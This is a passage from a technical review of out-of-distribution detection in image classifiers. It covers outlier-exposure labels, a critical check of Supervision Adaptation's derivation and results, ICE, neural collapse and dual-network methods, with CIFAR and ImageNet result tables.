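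| Label for outliers | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.0 | 0 | 74.7 | 0 |
| Extra class | 94.5 | −0.29 | 88.3 | −0.30 |
| Uniform target | 95.2 | −0.01 | 89.0 | −0.31 |
| Prior network | 94.7 | −0.20 | 90.3 | −0.35 |
| Ranking loss | 93.1 | −0.36 | 88.5 | −0.35 |

Training with outliers greatly improved detection and reduced accuracy only slightly on average. The effect on accuracy varied between cases. On CIFAR-100, the uniform target raised one network's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered another's by 1.2, and the extra class reduced accuracy no more than the other labels did. On CIFAR-10, the extra class reduced accuracy more than the uniform target or the prior network did, but by less than a third of a point, so any harm from the convexity problem was small.

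### Why outliers can disturb classification

*Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2023 conference paper by Wu, Jiang and colleagues, names three mechanisms by which outliers might interfere with learning the known classes: contradictory gradient, false likelihood and distribution shift.

*Contradictory gradient.* Cross-entropy raises the logit of the true class and lowers all the others. Wu and colleagues' principle is that training should never raise the logit of a class to which the image doesn't belong. The uniform target breaks this principle because the gradient of its loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, which is negative when $p_k < 1/K$. Suppose a network for cats, dogs and airplanes gives a bowl of soup probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The gradients are 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32, so a training step lowers the "cat" logit but raises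 the "dog" and "airplane" logits.

The energy loss lowers every logit of an outlier, as the principle requires. Its trouble comes from the familiar images, whose logits it raises for all classes, including wrong ones. Wu and colleagues show this for a version without margins. With the margins, the combined gradient for a wrong class $k$ on a familiar image scoring below $m_{\text{in}}$ is

$$p_k\bigl[1-2\lambda\,(m_{\text{in}}-S_{\text{energy}}(x))\bigr].$$

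At $\lambda=0.1$, the energy term weakens the usual downward push when the score is less than 5 below the margin, and reverses it when the score is lower than that. The term raises each logit in proportion to its probability, so it mostly reinforces the network's existing prediction, which helps if the prediction is right but does harm if it is wrong.

*False likelihood.* A logit measures how far an image's features lie beyond a dividing plane, not how close they are to typical members of the class. Suppose the features of cats are a single number $z$ with mean 2 and variance 1. The logit that classifies such data best is $2z-2$, apart from a constant for how common cats are. A typical cat at $z=2$ gets a logit of 2, and something at $z=6$, four standard deviations from the average cat, gets 10. A loss based on logits therefore treats the second image as a better example of a cat. Hein and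 colleagues proved that ReLU networks fail in the same way far from their training data, though here the failure is in the feature space.

*Distribution shift* here means that the features move during training. The uniform target pulls outliers towards the region between the classes, where an even split is natural. Suppose dogs have features near −1, cats near +1, and an outlier starts at +3. To reach 0 it has to pass through the cats, and while it is among them, training pushes the network to be certain about the cats but unsure about an outlier with nearly identical features. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional simulation in which the training steps move the points themselves. The simulation shows that such mixing can happen, but not how common it is, because a real network has hundreds of dimensions in which to route outliers around the known classes.

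Their remedy, called ICE, replaces each logit with a negative squared distance to a learned class centre:

$$h_k(x) = -(h(x)-m_k)^\top (LL^\top)^{-1}(h(x)-m_k)$$

The centres $m_k$ and the matrix $L$, which describes the spread of the features, are trained along with the rest of the network. The loss for familiar images is $-h_y(x)$, which draws them towards the centre of their class. The loss for outliers is $-\log(1-e^{\max_k h_k(x')})$, which pushes them away from the nearest centre instead of into the middle. The detection score $e^{\max_k h_k(x)}$ is 1 at a class centre and falls towards 0 far from all the centres.

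Wu and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that the CIFAR datasets were drawn from. They either fine-tuned a trained network for ten epochs or trained one from scratch for 100, with two outliers for every familiar image in each batch. The table gives their results, in per cent, for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with AUROC averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

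| Outlier loss | AUROC, fine-tuned | Accuracy, fine-tuned | AUROC, from scratch | Accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target | 98.40 | 95.23 | 98.97 | 94.88 |
| Energy | 98.78 | 95.88 | 99.10 | 94.13 |
| ICE | 98.96 | 96.02 | 99.16 | 96.38 |

The plain network had an accuracy of 95.11% and an AUROC of 90.82% with MSP. Training from scratch with the uniform target or the energy loss improved detection further but lowered accuracy, by up to one percentage point for the energy loss. Fine-tuning did not lower accuracy, and all three fine-tuned networks performed better than the plain one. Some of that gain may come from the ten extra epochs of training, since the comparison includes no network fine-tuned without outliers.

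ICE improved accuracy either way, reaching 77.74% on CIFAR-100, against 76.01% for the plain network and 75.82% for the uniform target. Its detection was similar to that of competing methods. Compared with the uniform target, its AUROC was slightly better (90.91% against 90.47%), but its FPR95 was worse (34.95% against 31.84%). The paper therefore provides stronger evidence for better classification than for better detection.

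An ablation, which changes one component at a time, gives some idea of which mechanism matters. Using the distance-based layer, which addresses false likelihood, with the energy loss changed accuracy from 94.13% to 93.95%. Keeping the ordinary layer but replacing the energy loss with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, which avoids contradictory gradients, raised accuracy to 95.81%. With separate outputs, the network can answer "no" to every class for an outlier and never has to raise one class in order to lower another. This change recovered most of the accuracy lost to the energy loss, though it also altered the treatment of familiar images.

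### The derivation of Supervision Adaptation

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to prevent outliers from disturbing classification, so they developed the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs described earlier. They argue that any label picked by hand is chosen without regard to the familiar data and so interferes with the network's learning of that data. Supervision Adaptation is meant to derive the label from the data instead.

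They start from the mutual information between images and labels in the mixture $P(x)$, of which a share $\varepsilon$ is outliers. To bring in the network, they multiply and divide by its prediction $p_y(x)$, which gives

$$I(X;Y) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{P_I(x,y)}\bigl[\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{P(x)}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_k a_k\log(a_k/b_k)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Keeping only the parts that involve the network, and giving the second a weight $\beta$, they arrive at an objective to maximise:

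$$\mathbb{E}_{P_I(x,y)}\bigl[\log p_y(x)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{P(x)}\Bigl[\sum_{k} P(k\mid x)\log p_k(x)\Bigr]$$

They read the quantities $-P(k\mid x)$ as the "supervision information" that outliers should receive.

Since $P(k\mid x)$ is unknown for outliers, the next step is to estimate it with one binary regression per class. The regression for class $k$ separates familiar images of that class from images in the whole mixture, using the function $D_k(x)=p_k(x)/(1+p_k(x))$. All the regressions share one network and the same outliers. Zhao and colleagues expect the shared outliers to push the known classes further apart and so improve accuracy.

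They then add the two objectives with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, replace some terms with simpler lower bounds, and set $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. The network maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_I(x,y)}\bigl[\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{P(x)}\bigl[R(x)\bigr],\qquad R(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(P_I(k)-p_k(x)\bigr)\log p_k(x),$$

where $P_I(k)$ is the share of class $k$ in the familiar training data.

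### What the objective does

When the classes are balanced, as in both CIFAR datasets, $P_I(k)=1/K$ and $R$ has a simple meaning. Write $u$ for the uniform distribution over the classes. The two KL divergences between $u$ and the prediction $p$ add up to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p)+D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,u)=\sum_k (u_k-p_k)(\log u_k-\log p_k).$$

Because $\log u_k$ is the same for every class and the differences $u_k-p_k$ sum to zero, the $\log u_k$ term disappears, leaving $-R(x)$. So $R$ is minus the symmetrised KL divergence between the prediction and an even split. It is 0 for an even split and negative for anything else. For ten classes, with one probability of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, the two divergences are 1.85 and 1.80, and $R=-3.65$.

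The first of these divergences is the usual uniform-target loss minus a constant. Supervision Adaptation therefore gives outliers the same ideal output as the hand-picked label it was meant to replace, and adds a second penalty that pushes in the same direction. In the example, the largest logit is pushed down with a gradient of 0.81 by the uniform target alone and 1.18 by $R$. Both push the other nine logits up, so the contradictory gradient that Wu and colleagues describe remains.

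Unlike standard outlier exposure, the objective averages $R$ over the whole mixture. In the experiments, $\varepsilon=0.05$, so familiar images make up 95% of the mixture. For these images, the loss rewards confidence in the true label and, less strongly, an even split across classes. With ten classes and $\alpha=0.2$, the two terms balance when the true class has a probability of about 0.76. This limits confidence more than label smoothing at its usual strength, which has a target of 0.91. Only the penalty applies to outliers, so their best output is still an even split, with 0.1 for each class, and the gap in confidence between the two groups can stay wide.

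The experiments may not have used this cap. The algorithm printed in the 2022 version applies $R$ only to outliers, while the one printed in the 2023 version also applies it to familiar images, but the two versions report almost identical scores.

### Checking the derivation

The final objective is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the argument given for it. The problem starts with the assumption that image-label pairs have the same distribution in the mixture as in the familiar data, $P(x,y)=P_I(x,y)$. As noted earlier, this would make the mixture identical to the familiar data. If one keeps the outliers and uses the formula anyway, the class probabilities $P(k\mid x)=P_I(x,k)/P(x)$ no longer sum to 1. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ they sum to 1.05 for an image that could only be familiar and to 0 for one that could only be an outlier, and a softmax output can't match either sum.

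Under the same assumption, the outliers also drop out of the mutual-information objective. Averaging over $P(x)$ and then over $P(k\mid x)$ is the same as averaging over $P_I(x,y)$, so the second term is just $-\beta$ times the first, and the whole objective reduces to

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_I(x,y)}\bigl[\log p_y(x)\bigr].$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta$ is 0.25 and the expression is three quarters of the ordinary cross-entropy loss. At $\beta=1$, the value in the original bound, the expression no longer depends on the network, because the information that images carry about their labels doesn't depend on the network either. Outliers re-enter the expression only when Zhao and colleagues substitute the network's prediction $p_k(x)$ for the unknown $P(k\mid x)$. The second term then becomes the entropy of the prediction, and maximising it spreads the probability out. This is a sensible goal,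 but it comes from the substitution rather than from mutual information.

The binary regressions have a sign problem. Standard logistic regression maximises $\log D$ on positive examples *plus* $\log(1-D)$ on negative ones, so that $D$ rises for the first group and falls for the second. The paper has a minus sign:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_I(x,y)}\bigl[\log D_y(x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{P(x)}\Bigl[\sum_k P_I(k)\log\bigl(1-D_k(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

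Both terms now increase with $D$, so the formula doesn't train the regressions to tell the groups apart. Oddly, the reversed sign makes the method behave as intended. Since $-\log(1-D_k)=\log(1+p_k)$, the second term for an outlier is the average of $\log(1+p_k)$ over the classes. With ten classes, that is 0.095 for an even split and 0.069 for complete certainty, so the printed sign favours the even split, while the standard sign would favour certainty. The regressions don't work as separate yes-or-no decisions, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1 and the network therefore can't reject every class.

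The preference for an even split is very weak at this stage. It becomes strong only after the final simplification, which replaces $\log(1+p_k)$ with the smaller $\log p_k$. At $p_k=0.01$, $\log(1+p_k)$ is about 0.01 and $\log p_k$ is about −4.61. The inequality is valid, but so loose that it turns a term that hardly matters into the usual uniform-target loss.

The method could still work, but the evidence for this has to come from the experiments, because the theory gives no reason to expect it to avoid the drawbacks of other outlier labels.

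### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18, VGG19, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging results over five trials. They used MSP as the score and tested detection on nine image datasets and two kinds of random noise. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, training used 2,500 outliers alongside 50,000 familiar images, a far smaller proportion than in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The table shows some of their results for ResNet18, in per cent. The last row comes from a separate comparison of outlier sources.

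| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 95.0 | 80.1 | 77.7 |
| Outlier exposure (ranking loss) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 89.0 | 77.6 |
| GODIN | 96.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 76.3 |
| FIG | 97.1 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 77.5 |
| Label smoothing | 86.7 | 95.1 | 83.2 | 78.8 |
| Mixup | 91.7 | 95.8 | 82.0 | 78.2 |
| Supervision Adaptation, main result | 98.9 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 78.6 |
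| Supervision Adaptation, TinyImageNet outliers | 98.1 | 95.1 | 93.0 | 78.6 |

GODIN changes how the network computes its confidence and uses no outliers. FIG, an earlier method from the same group, searches for the network's weak spots. On CIFAR-10, GODIN improves detection but lowers accuracy, while label smoothing improves accuracy but worsens detection. Supervision Adaptation has the best detection in the table and loses no accuracy.

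However, the main result overstates how well Supervision Adaptation performs. The text names TinyImageNet as the default source of outliers, but the method's main figures match those for LSUN to within 0.1 points across all four networks, both familiar datasets and both measures. The figures for outlier exposure match those for training on TinyImageNet. When Supervision Adaptation also uses TinyImageNet, FIG detects unfamiliar data better in six of the eight combinations of network and familiar dataset, without using any real outliers. On CIFAR-10 with VGG19, for example, FIG has an AUROC of 95.9% and Supervision Adaptation 92.4%.

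The comparison in the 2022 version is fairer because every method used the same outliers. Averaged over the same twelve combinations as before, Supervision Adaptation's AUROC is about 0.2 points higher than that of the best older label on each dataset. On CIFAR-10 it is 95.4%, against 95.2% for the uniform target, and on CIFAR-100 it is 90.5%, against 90.3% for the prior network. The later version left out the uniform target and the prior network but kept the ranking loss, which is the weakest of the older labels on CIFAR-10.

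The method stands out for its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy in eleven of the twelve combinations, by about 1 point on average, while all four older labels lowered it on average. The gains on CIFAR-10 are too small to mean much. In the main table they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 points, and three of the four are no larger than the reported variation between trials. A gain of 0.1 points means ten more images classified correctly out of 10,000. The paper also lists a variation of 0.0 for ordinary training on every network, which suggests that each of those results comes from a single trained network, not five.

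The CIFAR-100 gain may come from the pressure on familiar images, if that pressure was applied. Label smoothing exerts a similar pressure and raised accuracy by 1.1 points with ResNet18 and 1.4 with VGG19, though it slightly lowered accuracy for the other two networks. Applying $R$ to familiar images alone would show how much of the gain requires outliers, but the ablation doesn't include this test. In the ablation, ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-100 with each half of the method separately. The mutual-information half gave the best detection, while the binary regressions alone gave poor accuracy and weak detection. The weak detection is expected because, with 100 classes, the regressions' reward for an even split on an outlier exceeds that for complete certainty by only 0.003.

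The two aims still conflict somewhat within the method. Detection was best with $\alpha$ at about 0.5, but accuracy generally improved only with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so Zhao and colleagues chose 0.2 as a compromise. By the calculation above, $\alpha=0.5$ would lower the balance point for familiar images from 0.76 to about 0.53.

They also claim that every method designed to improve generalisation detects unfamiliar images less well than ordinary training, because these methods lower confidence on familiar images without restricting it on others. But in their own results, label smoothing and mixup both detect better than ordinary training with all four networks on CIFAR-100, and mixup does so with three on CIFAR-10. Smoothing on CIFAR-10 does fit the claim, lowering AUROC for every network. The CIFAR-100 results also disagree with those of Lee and Cheon, who found that smoothing made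 detection worse in all their tests. The effect of smoothing on MSP evidently depends on details of training that neither study isolates.

The test sets raise two further problems. One of the eleven always consists of images left over from the dataset that supplied the training outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that such overlap undermines fair assessment, and its benchmark forbids it. More seriously, several of the test sets contain known classes. VisDA includes computer-generated airplanes, cars, horses and trucks, all CIFAR-10 classes, and many COCO photographs show cats and dogs. By convention, a system should classify such images and not flag them. A network can score well on them by recognising which dataset a picture came from. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution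 Detection* (2025) warns that training with outliers encourages detectors to overfit to such differences between datasets.

Supervision Adaptation also processes only about a third as many images per second as ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the second term of the objective. The slowdown is surprisingly large, given that $R$ needs only a few operations on the network's outputs and the outliers add about 5% more images.

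All these results come from the group that designed the method. An independent replication with matched outliers would be more informative than another comparison against weak versions of competing methods.

### Later alternatives

More recent work has kept looking for outlier labels that interfere less. *AOE* (2026) argues that a uniform target suppresses differences between predictions too much, and so shrinks the margin between familiar and unfamiliar images. Its target is the network's own prediction for the outlier, softened with a learned temperature. For the bowl of soup with logits 5, 2 and 1, a temperature of 4 gives a target of 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20 instead of one third each. The gradient on "cat" falls from 0.60 to 0.39, and the upward pushes on "dog" and "airplane" also shrink. Unlike the even split favoured by Supervision Adaptation, this label adapts to each image. *AOE* proves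 that the best finite temperature compresses the predictions less than a uniform target would, but the theorem does not cover accuracy on the known classes.

Another approach makes outliers from familiar images. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) blends an image of a cat, for example, with images of other classes, and trains the network to learn that the blend is *not* a cat. This applies the complementary label from gray learning to artificial images. Mixup would instead teach the network that a similar blend is partly a cat. *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial outliers from the features of familiar images. Its stated reasons are that real outliers may not resemble the unfamiliar classes that matter, and that training the main classifier to fit a wide variety of them can lower its accuracy.

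Recent results with real outliers still show gains on one measure and losses on another. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers. Compared with standard outlier exposure, its method raised accuracy from 77.26% to 78.90% and cut FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57%, but AUROC fell from 85.78% to 80.78%. The detector improved at the single threshold used for FPR95 but became worse at ranking images overall.

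*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines outlier exposure with weight averaging, which merges the weights from several points in training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.94% with plain fine-tuning and 69.94% with averaging. Compared with averaging alone, the paper's correction to the averaged weights raised accuracy to 72.69%, still below plain fine-tuning. With the energy score, it also raised AUROC for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar from 85.4% to 90.1%.

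## Experiments on the geometry of learned features

Label smoothing tends to weaken detectors that use logits, but it can strengthen those that measure distances between features. Several groups have therefore studied how a network arranges images in feature space and whether packing each class tightly makes unfamiliar images easier to detect.

### Neural collapse

Training often continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported that during this late phase the features in the last hidden layer settle into a simple pattern, which they called neural collapse. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, define its four properties as limits that training approaches:

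- **Within-class collapse (NC1).** The features of all training images in a class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- **Simplex structure (NC2).** Measured from the average of all features, the class means have equal lengths and are spread as far apart in angle as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
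- **Alignment (NC3).** The last layer's weight vector $w_k$ points in the same direction as the mean of class $k$.
- **Nearest mean (NC4).** The network chooses the class whose mean is closest to the image's features.

The usual measure of within-class collapse compares the spread of features inside classes with the spread of the class means. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the average covariance of features around their own class mean, and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Then

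$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{trace}\bigl(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr).$$

The dagger denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is used because $\Sigma_B$ has no ordinary inverse when there are fewer classes than features. A low NC1 means strong collapse. For example, with one feature, two class means at −1 and +1, and a variance of 0.25 inside each class, NC1 is 0.125. If the variance falls to 0.01, NC1 falls to 0.005.

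### Collapse across the layers of a network

Harun and colleagues trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and measured collapse in its layers. They also measured each layer's detection error and transfer error on four other datasets. Detection error was FPR95 with the energy score, and transfer error was the error rate on the new classes.

NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with transfer error. A low NC1 means strong collapse, so the most collapsed layers were generally the best for detection and the worst for transfer. Harun and colleagues infer that a single feature space can't serve both purposes well. However, later layers have also had more processing aimed at separating the known classes, which could produce both correlations even if collapse itself had no effect.

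They describe a conflict between detection and transfer, but it doesn't extend to accuracy on familiar images. In the network they eventually built from VGG17, the more collapsed of two layers had both better detection and higher accuracy on familiar images.

### Separate layers for detection and transfer

Their remedy splits the network into an encoder, whose features should transfer well, and a projector, whose features should collapse. An image passes through the encoder, then the projector, then a final classifier. Detection and classification use the whole network, while transfer uses only the encoder.

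To prevent collapse in the encoder, they reward high differential entropy, which measures how spread out a continuous distribution is. Unlike the entropy of class probabilities, it can be negative. For a single normally distributed feature with standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\log\sigma + 1.42$. This is 1.42 at $\sigma=1$ and −3.19 at $\sigma=0.01$, and it falls without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

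The same happens with many classes. The entropy of all the features together is at most the average entropy of the individual classes plus $\log K$, the most that uncertainty about the class can add. For 100 classes, $\log K$ is only 4.6, so the total still goes to minus infinity if every class shrinks to a point. A loss that subtracts a multiple of this entropy would then become infinitely large, which rules out complete collapse.

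Entropy is hard to compute directly, so Harun and colleagues estimate it from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour in the training batch. After dropping constants, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \min_{i\neq n}\lVert \hat h_n-\hat h_i\rVert_2,$$

where $\hat h_n$ is the encoder's feature vector for image $n$, scaled to length 1. They add this to cross-entropy with a weight of 0.05. A batch of 512 images contains about five from each of the 100 classes, so once the classes have separated, an image's nearest neighbour usually belongs to its own class. The loss then pushes images of the same class apart, most strongly when they are very close together. They also replace batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the whole batch, with group normalisation, which treats each image separately.

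The projector has two layers with weights fixed in a simplex pattern throughout training, and it scales its output to length 1. For a square layer of width $D$, the weight matrix is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}}\left(I-\frac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by this matrix subtracts the average feature from each feature and stretches the result very slightly, which does nothing by itself to bring a class together. (The actual projector widens from 512 features to 2,048 and narrows again.) The argument for freezing the weights is that collapsed layers approach a simplex anyway, so imposing one should not reduce accuracy. The evidence that it promotes collapse is experimental. Compared with a trainable projector, the frozen one lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10%, while ID accuracy rose from 84.90% to 87.38%.

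The table compares the full method with plain networks, and all values are percentages. Transfer accuracy and FPR95 are averages over eight datasets. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

| Network | ID accuracy | Transfer accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, plain | 87.82 | 50.46 | 94.92 |
| VGG17, full method | 87.38 | 58.15 | 65.10 |
| ResNet-18, plain | 84.62 | 50.58 | 97.40 |
| ResNet-18, full method | 83.86 | 52.28 | 69.70 |
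| ViT-Tiny, plain | 68.22 | 47.32 | 90.17 |
| ViT-Tiny, full method | 67.96 | 47.37 | 83.16 |

The method greatly improved detection in the two convolutional networks and lowered ID accuracy by less than one point. Transfer improved substantially only for VGG17, and much of that gain came from the choice of normalisation. With batch normalisation, the full method's transfer accuracy was 48.04%, lower than the plain network's. Entropy regularisation added 2.71 points.

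More regularisation can also reduce ID accuracy. In a smaller experiment with ten ImageNet classes and no projector, raising the weight of the entropy term from 0 to 1 increased transfer accuracy from 22.22% to 35.04% but lowered ID accuracy from 90.8% to 87.2%.

The detection gains look large partly because the plain networks detected almost nothing. Random scores give an FPR95 of 95%, and the plain ResNet-18 did worse. Harun and colleagues trained all the networks with label smoothing and tested them only with the energy score, a combination that performed poorly in Abbasi's experiments on internet traffic. They did not test whether the plain networks would have done better with a distance-based score.

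Some of the test images meant to be unfamiliar also contained known classes. The Oxford Pets dataset includes Chihuahuas and boxers, which are both ImageNet-100 classes. All six networks in the table accepted at least 98% of a set of aircraft photographs as familiar, perhaps because aircraft wings are another known class.

### Collapse on training images and on new images

A detector has to separate familiar from unfamiliar images among those it has not seen before, so collapse on the training set matters only if it carries over to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that it often does not. When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, the features of the training images collapsed but those of the test images did not.

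Hui and colleagues distinguish two ways test images could collapse. In weak test collapse, the network maps every new image to one of the $K$ class points, possibly the wrong one. In strong test collapse, it maps every new image to the right one. They consider the strong form infeasible because their definition requires it for training sets of every size. Even a network trained on ten images would then need features that determine the best possible classification of any new image. The weak form is possible in principle, but they did not observe it either. Larger training sets brought test images closer to collapse but made training images collapse less.

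More collapse also did not reliably improve accuracy. In several of their experiments, networks with more collapse on the training set did worse on new images of the known classes and on transfer. They also cite earlier work in which networks that saw each training example at most once, and so would not be expected to collapse, matched the accuracy of networks trained to fit all their data.

The difference between training and test images could mislead a detector that learns the shape of each class from training features. Suppose the training features of one class have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. The Mahalanobis score measures distance from the class mean in units of these deviations. A test image from this class that lies 0.1 from the mean in the second direction is 100 units away, while an unfamiliar image that lies 1.0 from the mean in the first direction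 is 10 units away. The detector would therefore rate the familiar image as much more unusual than the unfamiliar one.

Some evidence suggests that directions with little variation cause problems in practice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) removed the directions in which training features varied least. In convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons.

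### Detectors based on collapse

Collapse can still be useful to a detector if it is incomplete. Liu and Qin observe that familiar features start to gather around the class weight vectors early in training. Within-class collapse and alignment together imply that, once the overall mean $\mu_G$ is subtracted, a training image's features point in the direction of the weight vector of its predicted class $c$. Unfamiliar images had no part in training, so their features have less reason to do so. The detector scores an image by

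$$S(x)=\frac{w_c^\top (h(x)-\mu_G)}{\lVert h(x)-\mu_G\rVert_2}+\alpha\lVert h(x)\rVert_1.$$

The first term is larger when the features point towards $w_c$. It is less reliable when familiar images form loose clusters, as in the ResNet-50 that Liu and Qin tested on ImageNet, so they added the second term, which is larger when the features are far from the origin. They explain that the class means can spread out into a simplex only if familiar features have a certain length, while unfamiliar features tend to stay nearer the origin. They choose the second term's weight, $\alpha$, using random noise as a stand-in for unfamiliar data. After 50 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, the score had an AUROC of 94.44% against house numbers, compared with 91.27% for MSP. It is also about as fast to compute as MSP.

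*MahaVar* (2026) detects unfamiliar images by how much their distances to the class means vary. In a perfect simplex, a familiar image is at distance zero from one class mean and equally far from all the others, whereas an image at the centre is equally far from every class mean, so its distances don't vary. *BootOOD* trains on artificial outliers and relies on another consequence of collapse, that familiar features have similar lengths in every class.

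Collapse also leaves spare directions in feature space for unfamiliar images. The features of familiar images mostly vary in about as many directions as there are classes, while a ResNet-18 has 512 feature dimensions. *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the spare directions by training on outliers with a loss that pushes outlier features towards right angles with every class weight vector. A second loss pulls the features of familiar images towards the weight vector of their own class. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 29.58%, 8.19 points lower than with standard outlier exposure. This is evidence that tight familiar clusters help when training also moves unfamiliar images elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence that tightening clusters helps without outliers.

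### A second network for what the first ignores

Zhao and Cao started from the opposite concern, that a classifier discards information a detector needs. Dual Representation Learning leaves a trained classifier unchanged and adds a second network, which is supposed to learn what the first ignored. If the first recognises dogs by the head, the second might use the body.

Let $d$ be the first network's representation of an image and $z$ the second network's. If the second network simply learned the labels, it might settle on the same features as the first. Zhao and Cao therefore subtract a correction from its output:

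$$c = z-\epsilon\bigl(\Sigma d+(z^\top d)\,z\bigr)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the first network's representations, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. The formula is the average of many random representations scattered around $z$, with slightly less weight on those that resemble $d$. The second network learns by cross-entropy on $c$ while the first stays fixed.

For a new image, the method computes softmax probabilities from both $d$ and $c$ and averages them. The class with the highest average is the prediction, and that average is the familiarity score. If both networks assign an ordinary dog a probability of 0.98 for "dog", the score is 0.98. If the first assigns a handbag with a dog's head 0.98 for "dog" but the second assigns it 0.10, the score is 0.54.

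The correction only weakly guarantees that the two networks use different information. The loss applies only to $c$, so the second network can adjust $z$ to offset what the formula subtracts, and no term measures how much information the two representations share. Zhao and Cao's heat maps fit their account. For a malamute, the first network focused on the head and the second on the body. But a few pictures can't establish how often the networks differ in this way.

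They tested the method with pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, and used eight datasets as unfamiliar data. The table gives average results as percentages. "Best post-hoc" is the highest average AUROC among six detectors applied to the first network alone. "Lowest rival FPR95" is the lowest FPR95 among seven methods that change the training.

| Familiar data | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, best post-hoc | AUROC, dual | FPR95, dual | Lowest rival FPR95 |
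|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |

The method had the best average AUROC on both datasets but not the best FPR95. On photographs of bird species, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was about 3 points higher than the method's with both familiar datasets.

Averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks often improves detection because they make different mistakes, even if neither is designed to capture what the other misses. At $\epsilon=0$ the method is an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Zhao and Cao found that raising $\epsilon$ slightly above zero improved detection, and that ordinary ensembles needed five networks to come close. The correction therefore seems to improve detection more than averaging alone. Its exact form matters little, since replacing $\Sigma$ with other matrices, including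 random ones, lowered average AUROC on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.2 points.

On its own, the second network was slightly better than the first at detection and slightly worse at classification. Together they were better at both tasks than either alone, so the method avoids a trade-off between accuracy and detection. However, it takes more computation, because it requires a second training run (200 epochs in these experiments) and every new image has to pass through both networks. A much smaller second network, with two hidden layers of 128 units, needed less computation but lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 80.0%.

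### Whether tighter clusters help detection

These findings seem hard to reconcile. According to the bottleneck argument, compression harms detection, but detection worked best in the most compressed layers of Harun and colleagues' network. Label smoothing tightens clusters, yet it often weakens confidence-based detectors.

Researchers disagree about what earlier experiments found. Harun and colleagues cite work by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that scaling features to unit length improves detection by strengthening collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites the same work as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection and that scaling partly offsets this harm.

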